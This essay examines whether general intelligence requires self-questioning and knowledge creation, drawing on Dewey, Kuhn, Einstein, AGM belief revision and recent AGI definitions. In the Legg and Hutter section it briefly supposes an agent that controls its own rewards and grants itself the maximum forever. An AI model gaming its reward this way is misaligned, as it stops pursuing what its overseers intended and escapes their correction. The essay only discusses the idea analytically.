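1. Whatever a system has learned contains errors, and some of the rest goes out of date.
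2. Some of the errors are in assumptions that the system uses to interpret everything else, including the evidence against them.
3. A system that can't examine such an assumption keeps failing wherever the assumption is false, however much time and information it has.
4. A general intelligence can become competent in any domain, given enough time and information.
5. So a general intelligence must be able to examine its assumptions.

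The fourth premise is close to a working definition that Bakshi (2026) calls "intentionally minimal" in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi also proposes a test of necessity: general intelligence requires a property only if a system without it would fail the definition across "some non-trivial class of domains". Self-questioning seems to pass, since the class would include every domain in which the system's teachers were badly wrong. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) does not mention doubt, but it similarly requires any plausible AGI to cope with situations unlike those in its training data. Thomas goes further and requires an "open-ended" discovery of errors, with no limit on how far correction can go.

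Engineers could notice the mistake and retrain the machine, but then the ability to keep up with medicine would belong to the machine and its engineers together, as with AI models and the researchers who diagnose and redesign them.

A harder case is a machine whose teachers happened to make no mistakes about anything basic. It would never fail in the way the argument describes, even though it couldn't question anything. A defender of the argument can reply that a change in the world or a worse teacher would destroy the machine's competence. But human competence wouldn't survive every change either, and nobody could learn anything in a world without regularities. So on this argument, the wider the range of circumstances we expect a general intelligence to cope with, the more of its own learning it must be able to question.

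### What critical thinking asks of a thinker

Philosophers of education have described what it takes to question one's own beliefs. In *How We Think*, John Dewey (1910) defined reflective thought as active, persistent and careful consideration of a belief in light of the grounds for it and the conclusions it leads to. He contrasted it with beliefs people pick up from tradition, instruction and imitation. He called these prejudices, even when there are good grounds for them, because the people who hold them have never considered those grounds.

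In Dewey's account, reflection starts with a particular difficulty. The thinker then suspends judgment, thinks of possible solutions and looks for facts that would support or refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* reproduces one of his examples, from a student who crossed a river every day by ferry. A long white pole with a gilded ball at its tip stuck out from the upper deck, and the student took it for a flagpole. But it was nearly horizontal, it had no pulley or cord, and the boat flew its flags elsewhere. The student considered an ornament and a wireless aerial, rejected both, and concluded that the pole showed the pilot which way the boat was pointing.

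Dewey thought it was futile to tell people to think in general, when nothing in their experience puzzles them. His method is therefore weak against the assumptions that matter most in the argument from error. A pathologist who believes the bacteria on a slide are contamination isn't puzzled by them. Dewey saw this danger and wrote that errors may support one another and weave "an ever larger and firmer fabric of misconception".

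*The Nature of Critical Thinking* (Ennis, 2011) describes abilities closer to what the pathologist needed. It defines critical thinking as reasonable and reflective thinking about what to believe or do. An ideal critical thinker is aware of their own basic beliefs and can identify unstated assumptions. They can also reason from premises they reject, "without letting the disagreement or doubt interfere with their thinking". A doctor in 1975 who doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach could still have asked what else would be true if they could, and then tested whether antibiotics helped.

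A panel of 46 experts, sponsored by the American Philosophical Association, described self-examination most fully. Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, reports that the panel asked thinkers to check their reasoning and results, and to judge how far ignorance, prejudice or emotion had influenced them. The panel then asked them to correct the errors they find and the causes of those errors, and to decide whether their conclusions must change.

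None of this shows that an intelligent being *must* question itself. The panel realised that it was describing an ideal, which perhaps no one fully meets, and nobody asked it to name the skills a critical thinker must have. Ennis lists monitoring one's own thinking among the abilities that help critical thinking but aren't part of it. Both accounts also describe goals for a curriculum. If schools have to teach these skills, then people can lack them, at least in developed form, and still be intelligent enough to go to school. The accounts describe good self-questioning, but the case that general intelligence requires it still depends on the argument from error.

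### Normal science and revolutions

Science offers a better test, because its history records what happened when people questioned their basic assumptions and when they didn't. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, which is solving puzzles within a shared paradigm. A paradigm is a past achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that serves as a model for further work, together with the concepts and standards that go with it. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist, not the paradigm.

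When a field accumulates enough failures that no one can resolve, or when one such failure comes to seem important enough, the field enters a crisis, and its members begin to discuss assumptions they used to take for granted. A revolution follows if they adopt a new paradigm. Normal science therefore requires the first two grades of self-questioning, correcting errors and giving up particular beliefs, and a revolution requires the third, framework revision.

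Kuhn thought that scientific revolutions also change the standards for a good answer. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers held that an explanation of motion had to describe bodies pushing one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, and his critics complained that this explained nothing. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most physicists had stopped asking for an explanation of gravity in terms of pushing.

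### What Einstein gave up in 1905

Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity shows how well hidden a basic assumption can be. In *Relativity*, Einstein (1920) asks the reader to imagine lightning striking a railway line in two distant places at the same time. He warns that what this means is harder to explain than it looks.

Physicists before Einstein assumed that simultaneity was absolute, meaning that if two events happened at the same time for one observer, they happened at the same time for all observers, however they moved. Nobody defended this as a theory, and Einstein later wrote that it had been "rooted unrecognized in the unconscious".

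He reached it by a long detour. According to John Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, Einstein worked for seven years or more on electricity, magnetism and light, and only in the last five or six weeks did he turn to simultaneity. He had good reasons to accept two principles that seemed to contradict each other:

- **Relativity:** the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion.
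- **The constancy of light:** light crosses empty space at a fixed speed *c*, whatever the motion of its source.

In Newtonian physics, velocities add. If a gun on a moving train fires a bullet forward, a person beside the track measures the bullet's speed as the train's speed plus the speed at which the bullet left the gun. If light behaved like this, it couldn't have the same speed for everyone. Einstein spent years trying to give up the second principle, with theories in which light behaved like bullets. One reason they failed was that light from an accelerating source could overtake light the source had emitted earlier.

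The contradiction disappeared once he asked how anyone could tell that two distant clocks agree. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, answered with a definition. Light leaves clock A when A reads *t*ₐ, reflects off clock B when B reads *t*ᵦ, and returns to A when A reads *t*′ₐ. The clocks agree if the two legs take equal times:

*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ = *t*′ₐ − *t*ᵦ

Now suppose a rod of length *r* moves forward at speed *v*, with clock A at the back and clock B at the front, and both clocks agree with clocks on the ground. Seen from the ground, light takes *r*/(*c* − *v*) to go from A to B, because the front of the rod is moving away from it, and *r*/(*c* + *v*) to return, because the back is moving toward it. If the rod is 240,000 km long as measured from the ground and moves at 60% of the speed of light, these times are about 2 seconds and half a second. If A reads 0 when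 the light leaves, it reads 2.5 when the light returns. By the definition, B should have read 1.25 at the reflection, but it read 2. Observers on the rod conclude that B is three quarters of a second fast, while observers on the ground say that the clocks agree. Neither group has made a mistake, so two events can be simultaneous for one group and not for the other.

A great deal had rested on the old assumption. To measure a moving rod, someone has to mark where both ends are *at the same time*, so observers who disagree about simultaneity also disagree about length. The simple addition of velocities fails too. Einstein replaced *v* + *w* with

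*V* = (*v* + *w*) / (1 + *vw*/*c*²)

Two speeds of 60% of *c* combine to about 88% of *c*, where the old rule gave 120%. If *w* is *c*, then *V* is also *c*, whatever *v* is, so the two principles are compatible after all.

More data alone would not have forced this change. One of Einstein's main clues was that a magnet and a coil of wire produce the same current whichever of them moves. The existing theory already predicted this, but it troubled him that the theory gave two quite different explanations of the same observation, one with an electric field around the magnet and one without. Experiments had also failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz could account for the best-known failures by supposing that moving bodies shrink slightly. Clocks couldn't settle the matter by themselves either,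 because comparing distant clocks requires a signal and an assumption about how long it takes in each direction.

Einstein credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him take the crucial step. Norton points out that neither had analysed the simultaneity of distant events. Einstein took from them a general suspicion of concepts that go beyond experience, and applied it to simultaneity himself. The suspicion alone wasn't enough, and Norton thinks desperation after years of failure gave him much of the courage to act on it. This fits Dewey's view that doubt needs a specific difficulty to work on.

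The episode shows that some problems can be solved only by revising the framework. But general intelligence can't require the ability to do what Einstein did, since almost nobody can do it. Lorentz had most of the same mathematics and didn't take the step. He understood Einstein's theory well enough to lecture on it, but he preferred to keep the ether and a true time. Every year, physics students give up absolute simultaneity because a teacher shows them the argument. Following a good argument against a basic assumption is much easier than finding one, and it is a far more plausible requirement for general intelligence.

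### How to revise beliefs without questioning anything

Logicians have a precise theory of how to change one's mind, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a set of beliefs. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever is necessary to keep the set consistent.

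Take a pathologist in 1975 with three beliefs about a tissue sample:

- *s*: this sample came straight from a patient's stomach.
- *s → n*: if it came straight from a stomach, it has no live bacteria in it.
- *n*: it has no live bacteria in it.

A technician now reports ¬*n*, that the sample does have live bacteria in it. If the pathologist merely expands *K* by ¬*n*, she believes both *n* and ¬*n*, and in classical logic every sentence whatever follows from a contradiction. So she has to contract first. Giving up *n* isn't enough, because the first two beliefs imply it. The largest sets of her three beliefs that don't imply *n* are {*s*} and {*s → n*}, so she has to choose between them or give up both. Then she adds the report. In symbols, where ÷ stands for contraction and \* for revision:

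*K* \* ¬*n* = (*K* ÷ *n*) + ¬*n*

If the pathologist keeps *s*, she believes that a sample from a stomach contains live bacteria, so she must reject the textbook rule. If she keeps the rule, she must conclude that the sample didn't come straight from a stomach, and she blames contamination. Both results are consistent, so she can't choose between them by logic alone. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the least "entrenched" beliefs first, and generally keeping laws of nature over single facts because laws explain more. If she follows this advice, she keeps the rule and remains wrong about ulcers, even though her revision is orderly and economical.

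The theory also has a postulate called Success. It requires the new sentence to be among the agent's beliefs after every revision:

*p* ∈ *K* \* *p*

So the pathologist must believe the report, even if the technician mixed up the slides. If a second technician reports *n* an hour later, she must believe that instead, without asking which technician is more reliable. AGM therefore describes an agent that revises its beliefs without questioning where the new ones come from. Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, and logicians have built models without it. In Makinson's version, the agent rejects any input that conflicts with a set of core beliefs. In another, it accepts only inputs from a set of credible sentences. These agents are harder to fool, but whoever builds the model decides in advance which beliefs are core or which sentences are credible, and the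 agent cannot reconsider that decision.

The language of AGM can't express a belief about one's own beliefs, although later logics can. So an agent could satisfy every postulate and give up false beliefs without examining itself at all. This makes the second grade of self-questioning rather easy to reach. It also shows why the argument from error requires more than revision. The medical machine could revise its beliefs about each sample exactly as AGM requires without ever questioning the rule about acid.

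### How much can be open to question

Kuhn would object that science needs commitment as much as doubt. For about sixty years after Newton, calculations from his law of gravity gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law. Two years later he announced that the law was correct and that the error came from approximations he and others had used. Physicists who abandoned their framework at every discrepancy would never have finished the calculation. They would also miss important discrepancies, because only someone with exact expectations can notice a small one.

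This is good advice about how *often* to question a framework, but it doesn't show that a thinker can do without the ability to question one. Clairaut questioned Newton's law and then his own mathematics, and he needed to be able to do both.

A harder case from Kuhn's history is the chemist Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774 but interpreted it through the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. He defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, long after most chemists had dropped it. If Priestley couldn't revise his framework, then either he lacked general intelligence or the condition is false. But his defense of phlogiston is evidence of stubbornness about chemistry rather than a general inability to question what he had learned, since he had grown up a strict Calvinist and argued his way to Unitarianism, which denies the Trinity. A scientific community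 can also revise its framework without converting every member, because younger scientists can replace the older ones. A defender of the condition therefore has reason to say whether it applies to individuals or to groups.

Another objection is that nobody can question everything at once. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people test their beliefs against experience as a group, so a person can keep any one belief by changing others, as the pathologist keeps her rule by blaming contamination. He also concluded that any belief can be revised. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

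In notes from the last years of his life, published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that doubts depend on certain propositions staying fixed, as a door needs hinges to turn. Someone testing a tissue sample has to trust that the microscope didn't come into existence a minute ago and that the word "bacteria" still means what it meant yesterday. Doubting all this would make the test impossible rather than more thorough.

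One of Wittgenstein's examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the moon, but people landed there in 1969, the year *On Certainty* was published. He had allowed for such changes by comparing what we take for granted to a riverbed, which guides the water but can itself shift. We can take a proposition for granted in one inquiry and question it in the next.

The self-questioning condition can accept all of this if it is stated with care. Write *Q*(*a*, *t*) for "the system can question assumption *a* at time *t*". Compare:

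- For every *a* there is some *t* such that *Q*(*a*, *t*).
- There is some *t* such that, for every *a*, *Q*(*a*, *t*).

Quine, Neurath and Wittgenstein give reasons to reject the demand that a thinker be able to question all its beliefs at once. A weaker requirement is that the system be able to question each belief eventually, but even that may be too much. For instance, someone who argues against the principle that contradictions can't be true normally relies on that principle to show that their opponents are wrong.

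Judging a standard raises the same problem, because it takes another standard, which needs judging too. Lewis Carroll illustrated this regress in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule of inference as a further premise, then the rule for using *that* premise, and so on for ever. A thinker who examined every rule before using it would never draw a conclusion, so every thinker uses some rules without examining them first.

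People can still revise standards one at a time. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeats became regular. A large trial then found that patients on some of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Doctors gave up their standard because they held on to a more basic one, that treatment should keep patients alive. A machine could keep that aim forever and still correct every mistake in the textbooks of 1975.

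So the argument supports the first two grades, correcting errors and giving up beliefs, and a limited form of the third. If we expect a system to cope where its teachers were badly wrong, it must be able to give up even a basic assumption when it meets a good enough reason, while relying on others that it could question later. Somebody else may supply the reason. The argument supports only the part of the fourth grade that concerns revising working standards, like the one the heart doctors abandoned. It does not support requiring a general intelligence to be able to revise its final goals.

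## The view that neither ability is required: minimal definitions

The argument from error applies only if we expect a general intelligence to become competent everywhere, even where its teachers were badly wrong. Many AI researchers expect less, and define general intelligence by how many kinds of task a system can do or learn, and how well. Most of their definitions don't mention discovery or doubt, but a definition can require an ability without naming it if some of the tasks are impossible without that ability.

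### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most precise of these definitions is a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter condensed definitions from psychologists and other experts into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The formula adds up its success over all environments:

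*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*, summing over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
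- *K(μ)* is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- *Υ(π)*, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should try simple hypotheses first. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

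Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 and a weight of 1/8, and the other with a complexity of 5 and a weight of 1/32. A specialist always does the same thing, which earns 1 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other. A learner has to spend some time finding out how each environment works, so it earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.8 in the other.

- Specialist: 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.125
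- Learner: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.8 = 0.1375

The learner scores slightly higher, but if it had earned only 0.7 in the simpler environment, it would have lost even with a perfect result in the other. But the real formula covers infinitely many environments, and a specialist fails in nearly all of them. Legg and Hutter say that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score below a crude program that only tallies which actions have led to rewards. They also point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

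To do well on this measure, an agent has to learn things that are new to it and give up some of its beliefs. If the coins in the guessing game are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. But the formula doesn't account for what anyone else knows, so a player who spots the bias gets the same reward whether or not others already knew about it. Some environments in *E* do reward original research. But an environment that took 20 bits to describe would have a weight of about a millionth, and anything resembling real research would take far more bits, so an agent could fail there and barely lower its score.

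Legg and Hutter expect creativity to help an agent in difficult environments, and they value it only to the extent that it helps. They are stricter about goals. If an agent controlled its own rewards, they write, the framework would become meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. Their definition therefore conflicts with the strongest reading of the self-questioning condition, on which a general intelligence must be able to revise its own final goals, because an agent that did so would be pursuing something the formula doesn't measure.

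The formula has two limits as an answer to the question of what general intelligence requires. It ranks agents but sets no minimum score for general intelligence. And nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter called AIXI, extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting, and no computer can run it.

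### Skills, levels and percentages

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote this definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Chollet measures efficiency over a range of tasks, accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in an unfamiliar card game, a test of their final skill would score them equally. Chollet's measure would rank someone who needed ten hands to reach that level above someone who needed ten thousand.

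A system that can't acquire new skills scores zero on this measure, however skilled it already is. So Chollet requires knowledge that is new to the learner. It doesn't have to be new to everyone, since the card game could be five hundred years old, and the learner only has to question its own wrong guesses about the rules.

Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. They compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so illiterate adults don't lower the standard for writing English. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging", the level below Competent.

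A system doesn't have to think or understand as people do to reach any of these levels. But Morris and colleagues call learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help "key prerequisites" for generality. Requiring learning is consistent with ignoring processes, since learning is something a system can do. To know when to ask for help, a system needs some awareness of the limits of its knowledge. Morris and colleagues require no discoveries below the highest levels, and they don't think discoveries make a system general. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

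Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and divided them into ten areas worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. By their definition, a system is an AGI if it scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got 0% for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-5.

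Several of the tests, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, call for ideas that are new to the person taking them. The test closest to self-questioning is a card-sorting test worth 1% of the total. In the usual version, the examiner has a secret rule, such as sorting by colour, and tells the person only whether each card is sorted correctly. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the person has to notice and abandon the old one. GPT-5 scored zero on it. Since only a total of 100% counts as AGI, a system that failed only this test would not be an AGI.

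Shane Legg has since split the term in two. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview from December 2025, in which he described "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. He would test for minimal AGI by giving a system all the typical tasks, then having teams of people spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of how it works. His co-founder Demis Hassabis prefers a stricter standard for the term.

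| Definition | New knowledge required | Self-questioning required |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, for a high score | How unfamiliar environments work | Dropping guesses that stop earning reward |
| Chollet, for a high score | New skills, from little practice | Dropping wrong guesses while learning |
| Morris and colleagues | New tasks | Knowing when to ask for help |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, for 100% | Unstated rules, new ideas, lasting memories of recent events | Noticing that a rule no longer works |
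| Legg's minimal AGI | Whatever typical cognitive tasks involve | Whatever typical cognitive tasks involve |
| Legg's full AGI | Scientific theories new to the world | Whatever inventing such theories involves |

### An argument from ordinary people

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They started from a common informal definition, under which a general intelligence is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

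Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, reports that they consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is about the level of a Turing test, and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, problem solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four thought that the best language models had reached the lower two tiers, and that this was enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

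1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We don't require revolutionary discoveries, because hardly anyone makes one.
4. It would be unfair to require more of a machine than of a person.
5. Current language models do at least as well as many people whom we already count as generally intelligent.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

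Only the third step bears on the knowledge-creation condition. It shows that a general intelligence need not have *made* a great discovery, but the condition requires being *able* to create new knowledge. A bus driver who has never discovered anything may only have lacked the time, the training or the interest. To refute the strong reading, Chen and his co-authors would need an example of someone who is generally intelligent but could not discover anything new to the world under any circumstances. The third step is also about "revolutionary" discoveries, while the condition covers any new knowledge. A gardener who works out why the beans fail at one end of a particular plot may know something that nobody has known before.

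Their starting definition doesn't settle the matter either, because "a human" could mean a typical human, who can't do original physics, or any human who ever lived, including Einstein. Under the second reading, it's unclear whether a machine that can do "almost all" of what humans can do must be able to do work like Einstein's. Morris and colleagues had already complained that definitions of this kind don't specify which tasks and which people they mean.

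### An oracle without goals

Some critics think that a general intelligence must have goals of its own. Chen and his co-authors reply by imagining a system like the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess who answered visitors' questions in ancient Greece. The system answers accurately, but only when someone asks. They say, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that such a system could be intelligent without initiating anything, and so could a language model.

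If they are right, the oracle is a counterexample to the claim that a general intelligence must be able to revise its final goals, since it has none. Will Conner, who discussed the article at Daily Nous, thought they had asserted this without arguing for it. Conner finds it plausible that a general intelligence must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The complaint about the missing argument is fair, but the oracle could have goals in a modest sense. If a visitor asks how to get from Athens to Delphi by Thursday, the oracle has to adopt the aim of finding a ship and drop it if the harbour is closed, though it would never question whether visitors deserve answers.

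The oracle is a weaker counterexample to the knowledge-creation condition. Elsewhere in the article, Chen and his co-authors imagine an entity that answers *any* question accurately. If people asked it what dark matter is, or how to cure a disease that no doctor can cure, its answers would be new to the world. So this oracle either creates knowledge or started with knowledge that nobody else had. An oracle that knew only what people already know would be a better counterexample, but it would repeat every mistake its sources had made, so it would be much less obviously a general intelligence.

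### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published a well-known objection to every definition that looks only at behaviour, which Legg and Hutter discuss. In his example, programmers write down every conversation a person could have with a machine in an hour, and store a sensible reply for each point in each conversation in a table. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. The machine would pass a Turing test even though it does nothing except look up replies.

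Such a table is absurdly large. Even if a person had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations of twenty turns, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the earth. But a definition has to give the right answer for imaginary cases too, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin insists in the discussion at Daily Nous. He says nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. When another person behaves sensibly, we infer that what goes on in them is like what goes on in us. It is reasonable to withdraw that inference about a machine when we learn that engineers built it to produce the same output.

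Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care. If the table copes with a huge range of environments, it has an amazing ability to solve problems, and for them that is all intelligence means. Their answer is consistent, but it commits them to calling a table intelligent even though it contains no thought that its programmers didn't have first and can't doubt any of its entries. If the table is a general intelligence, then general intelligence requires neither creating knowledge nor questioning what one has learned, even on the weak readings of those conditions. People who find the table obviously unintelligent will take the same example as a reason to reject the definition.

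The table would even pass most tests of learning. If someone teaches the machine an invented word, it can use the word correctly later, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far and the programmers foresaw this conversation. But they couldn't store an answer that nobody knew. The table could provide a new cure only if the programmers had discovered it while filling in the entries. A request for knowledge new to the world would therefore expose the table, while ordinary tasks would not. That is a good reason to value discovery as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires discovery, because the table also lacks many other things, including any reasoning.

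In some real cases, similar behaviour comes from different processes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly about people, because pigeons fail at so many other things, but those failures are also behaviour. The table is a harder case because, by assumption, it doesn't fail at anything on the list.

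Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, uses the difference between processes in another way. The argument is that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do by the fact that they were built to predict text through statistical optimisation. Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. No machine that works as designed could meet this standard, and neither could a person once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. The argument also overestimates how well we understand language models. "We do not understand why we were successful," Bergen says in Johnson's account. We can know that engineers trained a system to predict text and still know little about how it predicts text well.

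### Whether the bar moved

Gary Marcus thinks that people who announce AGI have first weakened its definition. In 2023 Legg defined AGI as a machine that does better than the typical person at nearly every mental task ordinary people can do. Marcus compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He had earlier proposed defining AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to ours, and he says nobody objected at the time. He had also offered a bet on five tasks, two of which untrained people can't do. Marcus thinks "the ability to cope with new things" makes an intelligence general, and that a high score on familiar tests isn't good evidence of this ability because the answers may have been in the training data.

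The historical part of this charge is doubtful, because there seems never to have been one agreed standard to lower. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel were already setting the standard in 2001 at what people can typically do, though Legg is one of those colleagues and so isn't a neutral source. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations, which is a different standard.

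Marcus has a better point about tests. A student who has memorised last year's exam paper may get full marks and still be unable to do the subject. In their reply to Chen, he and his co-authors say that models which do well on medical benchmarks become unstable when someone changes the questions slightly. Some of their other evidence is already out of date. They played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, saying that the solutions quickly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

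A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) made a related complaint. Chen and his co-authors don't require the machine to match both the best number theorist and the best physicist, since no single person does, but no single person has read most of the internet either. The reader compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its speed against a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Chollet's measure would take the machine's advantages into account. Chen and his co-authors reject that approach, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but they and Chollet disagree about whether it is also true of intelligence.

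None of this supports the strong conditions, because coping with new things requires learning, and perhaps dropping a rule that has stopped working, but not discovering something nobody knew. Marcus also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not require scientific discovery.

### Feser's objections

The philosopher Edward Feser objects to the definition itself. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and his co-authors of breaking three rules that logic students learn:

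- **The definition is circular.** It explains intelligence through cognitive tasks, and "cognitive" usually means "requiring intelligence".
- **It is too broad.** If a miner defines gold as a yellow metal, he can't use the definition to show that his find is gold and not pyrite. Likewise, a definition by tasks can't separate intelligence from a clever imitation.
- **It misses the essence.** Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but those are effects of what water is. Language, mathematics and science are in the same way effects of intelligence.

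Hendrycks and colleagues remove the circularity by providing a list of tasks. We can check whether a machine passes the card-sorting test without knowing what "cognitive" means. The objection that the definition is too broad is stronger, but only for those who already believe that a perfect imitation of intelligence would not be intelligence. Feser believes this, and compares AI to a stage magician, whose tricks can keep improving without ever becoming magic. An opponent could compare it to a calculator, which gives us the correct sums if it imitates addition perfectly.

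Feser holds that the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that mathematics and language can't be the essence, because immaturity or brain damage can block them in someone who is intelligent. A reader of his blog replied that brain damage can also stop a person from forming concepts and reasoning. Feser rejects the minimal definition by tasks, but his own definition is also minimal in that it requires neither discovery nor self-questioning. Someone could meet it by forming the concept of a triangle, learning Euclid's axioms and deriving the old theorems for a lifetime without doubting anything.

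### A system that stops learning tonight

Another argument is that a system could meet a definition based only on today's tasks without being able to learn, and would fail as soon as the tasks changed. Such a system could do every cognitive task people do today as well as a competent adult, then lose the ability to learn. It would keep filling in tax returns under the old rules after parliament changed them, and it couldn't read the images from a new kind of hospital scanner.

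How soon that matters depends on the pace of change. If 3% of tasks changed each year, the system could still do about three quarters of them after ten years, and it would take about 23 years to fall below half. One could say that the system was generally intelligent at midnight and slowly became less so, just as an athlete can be fit today without staying fit. People who can no longer form new memories are a similar case. But general intelligence is supposed to cover an open range of problems, and this system's range is fixed at midnight. It already lacks something before any law changes, because it couldn't cope if one did.

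Current language models differ from this system. Engineers usually stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before they release it, so in that sense it has stopped learning, but it can still apply the new tax law if someone pastes the text into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that uses working memory in place of long-term memory. They say that it is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They write that a system that scored 90% on their scale but zero for storing memories would be severely limited by a kind of "amnesia".

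This is a good argument against definitions that consist of a fixed list of skills. It gives modest support to the knowledge-creation condition, because the system only has to learn a new tax law that parliament has already written. The system also has to stop believing the old law. That is the second grade of self-questioning, and it doesn't require doubting anything deeper.

### What the definitions already require

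This argument doesn't apply to most minimal definitions, because they include learning. Morris and colleagues list it as a prerequisite, Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the score, and Chollet measures mainly learning. Even Legg's minimal AGI seems to need it, because most people typically do things that require learning, such as starting a new job, finding their way round an unfamiliar town and getting used to a new phone.

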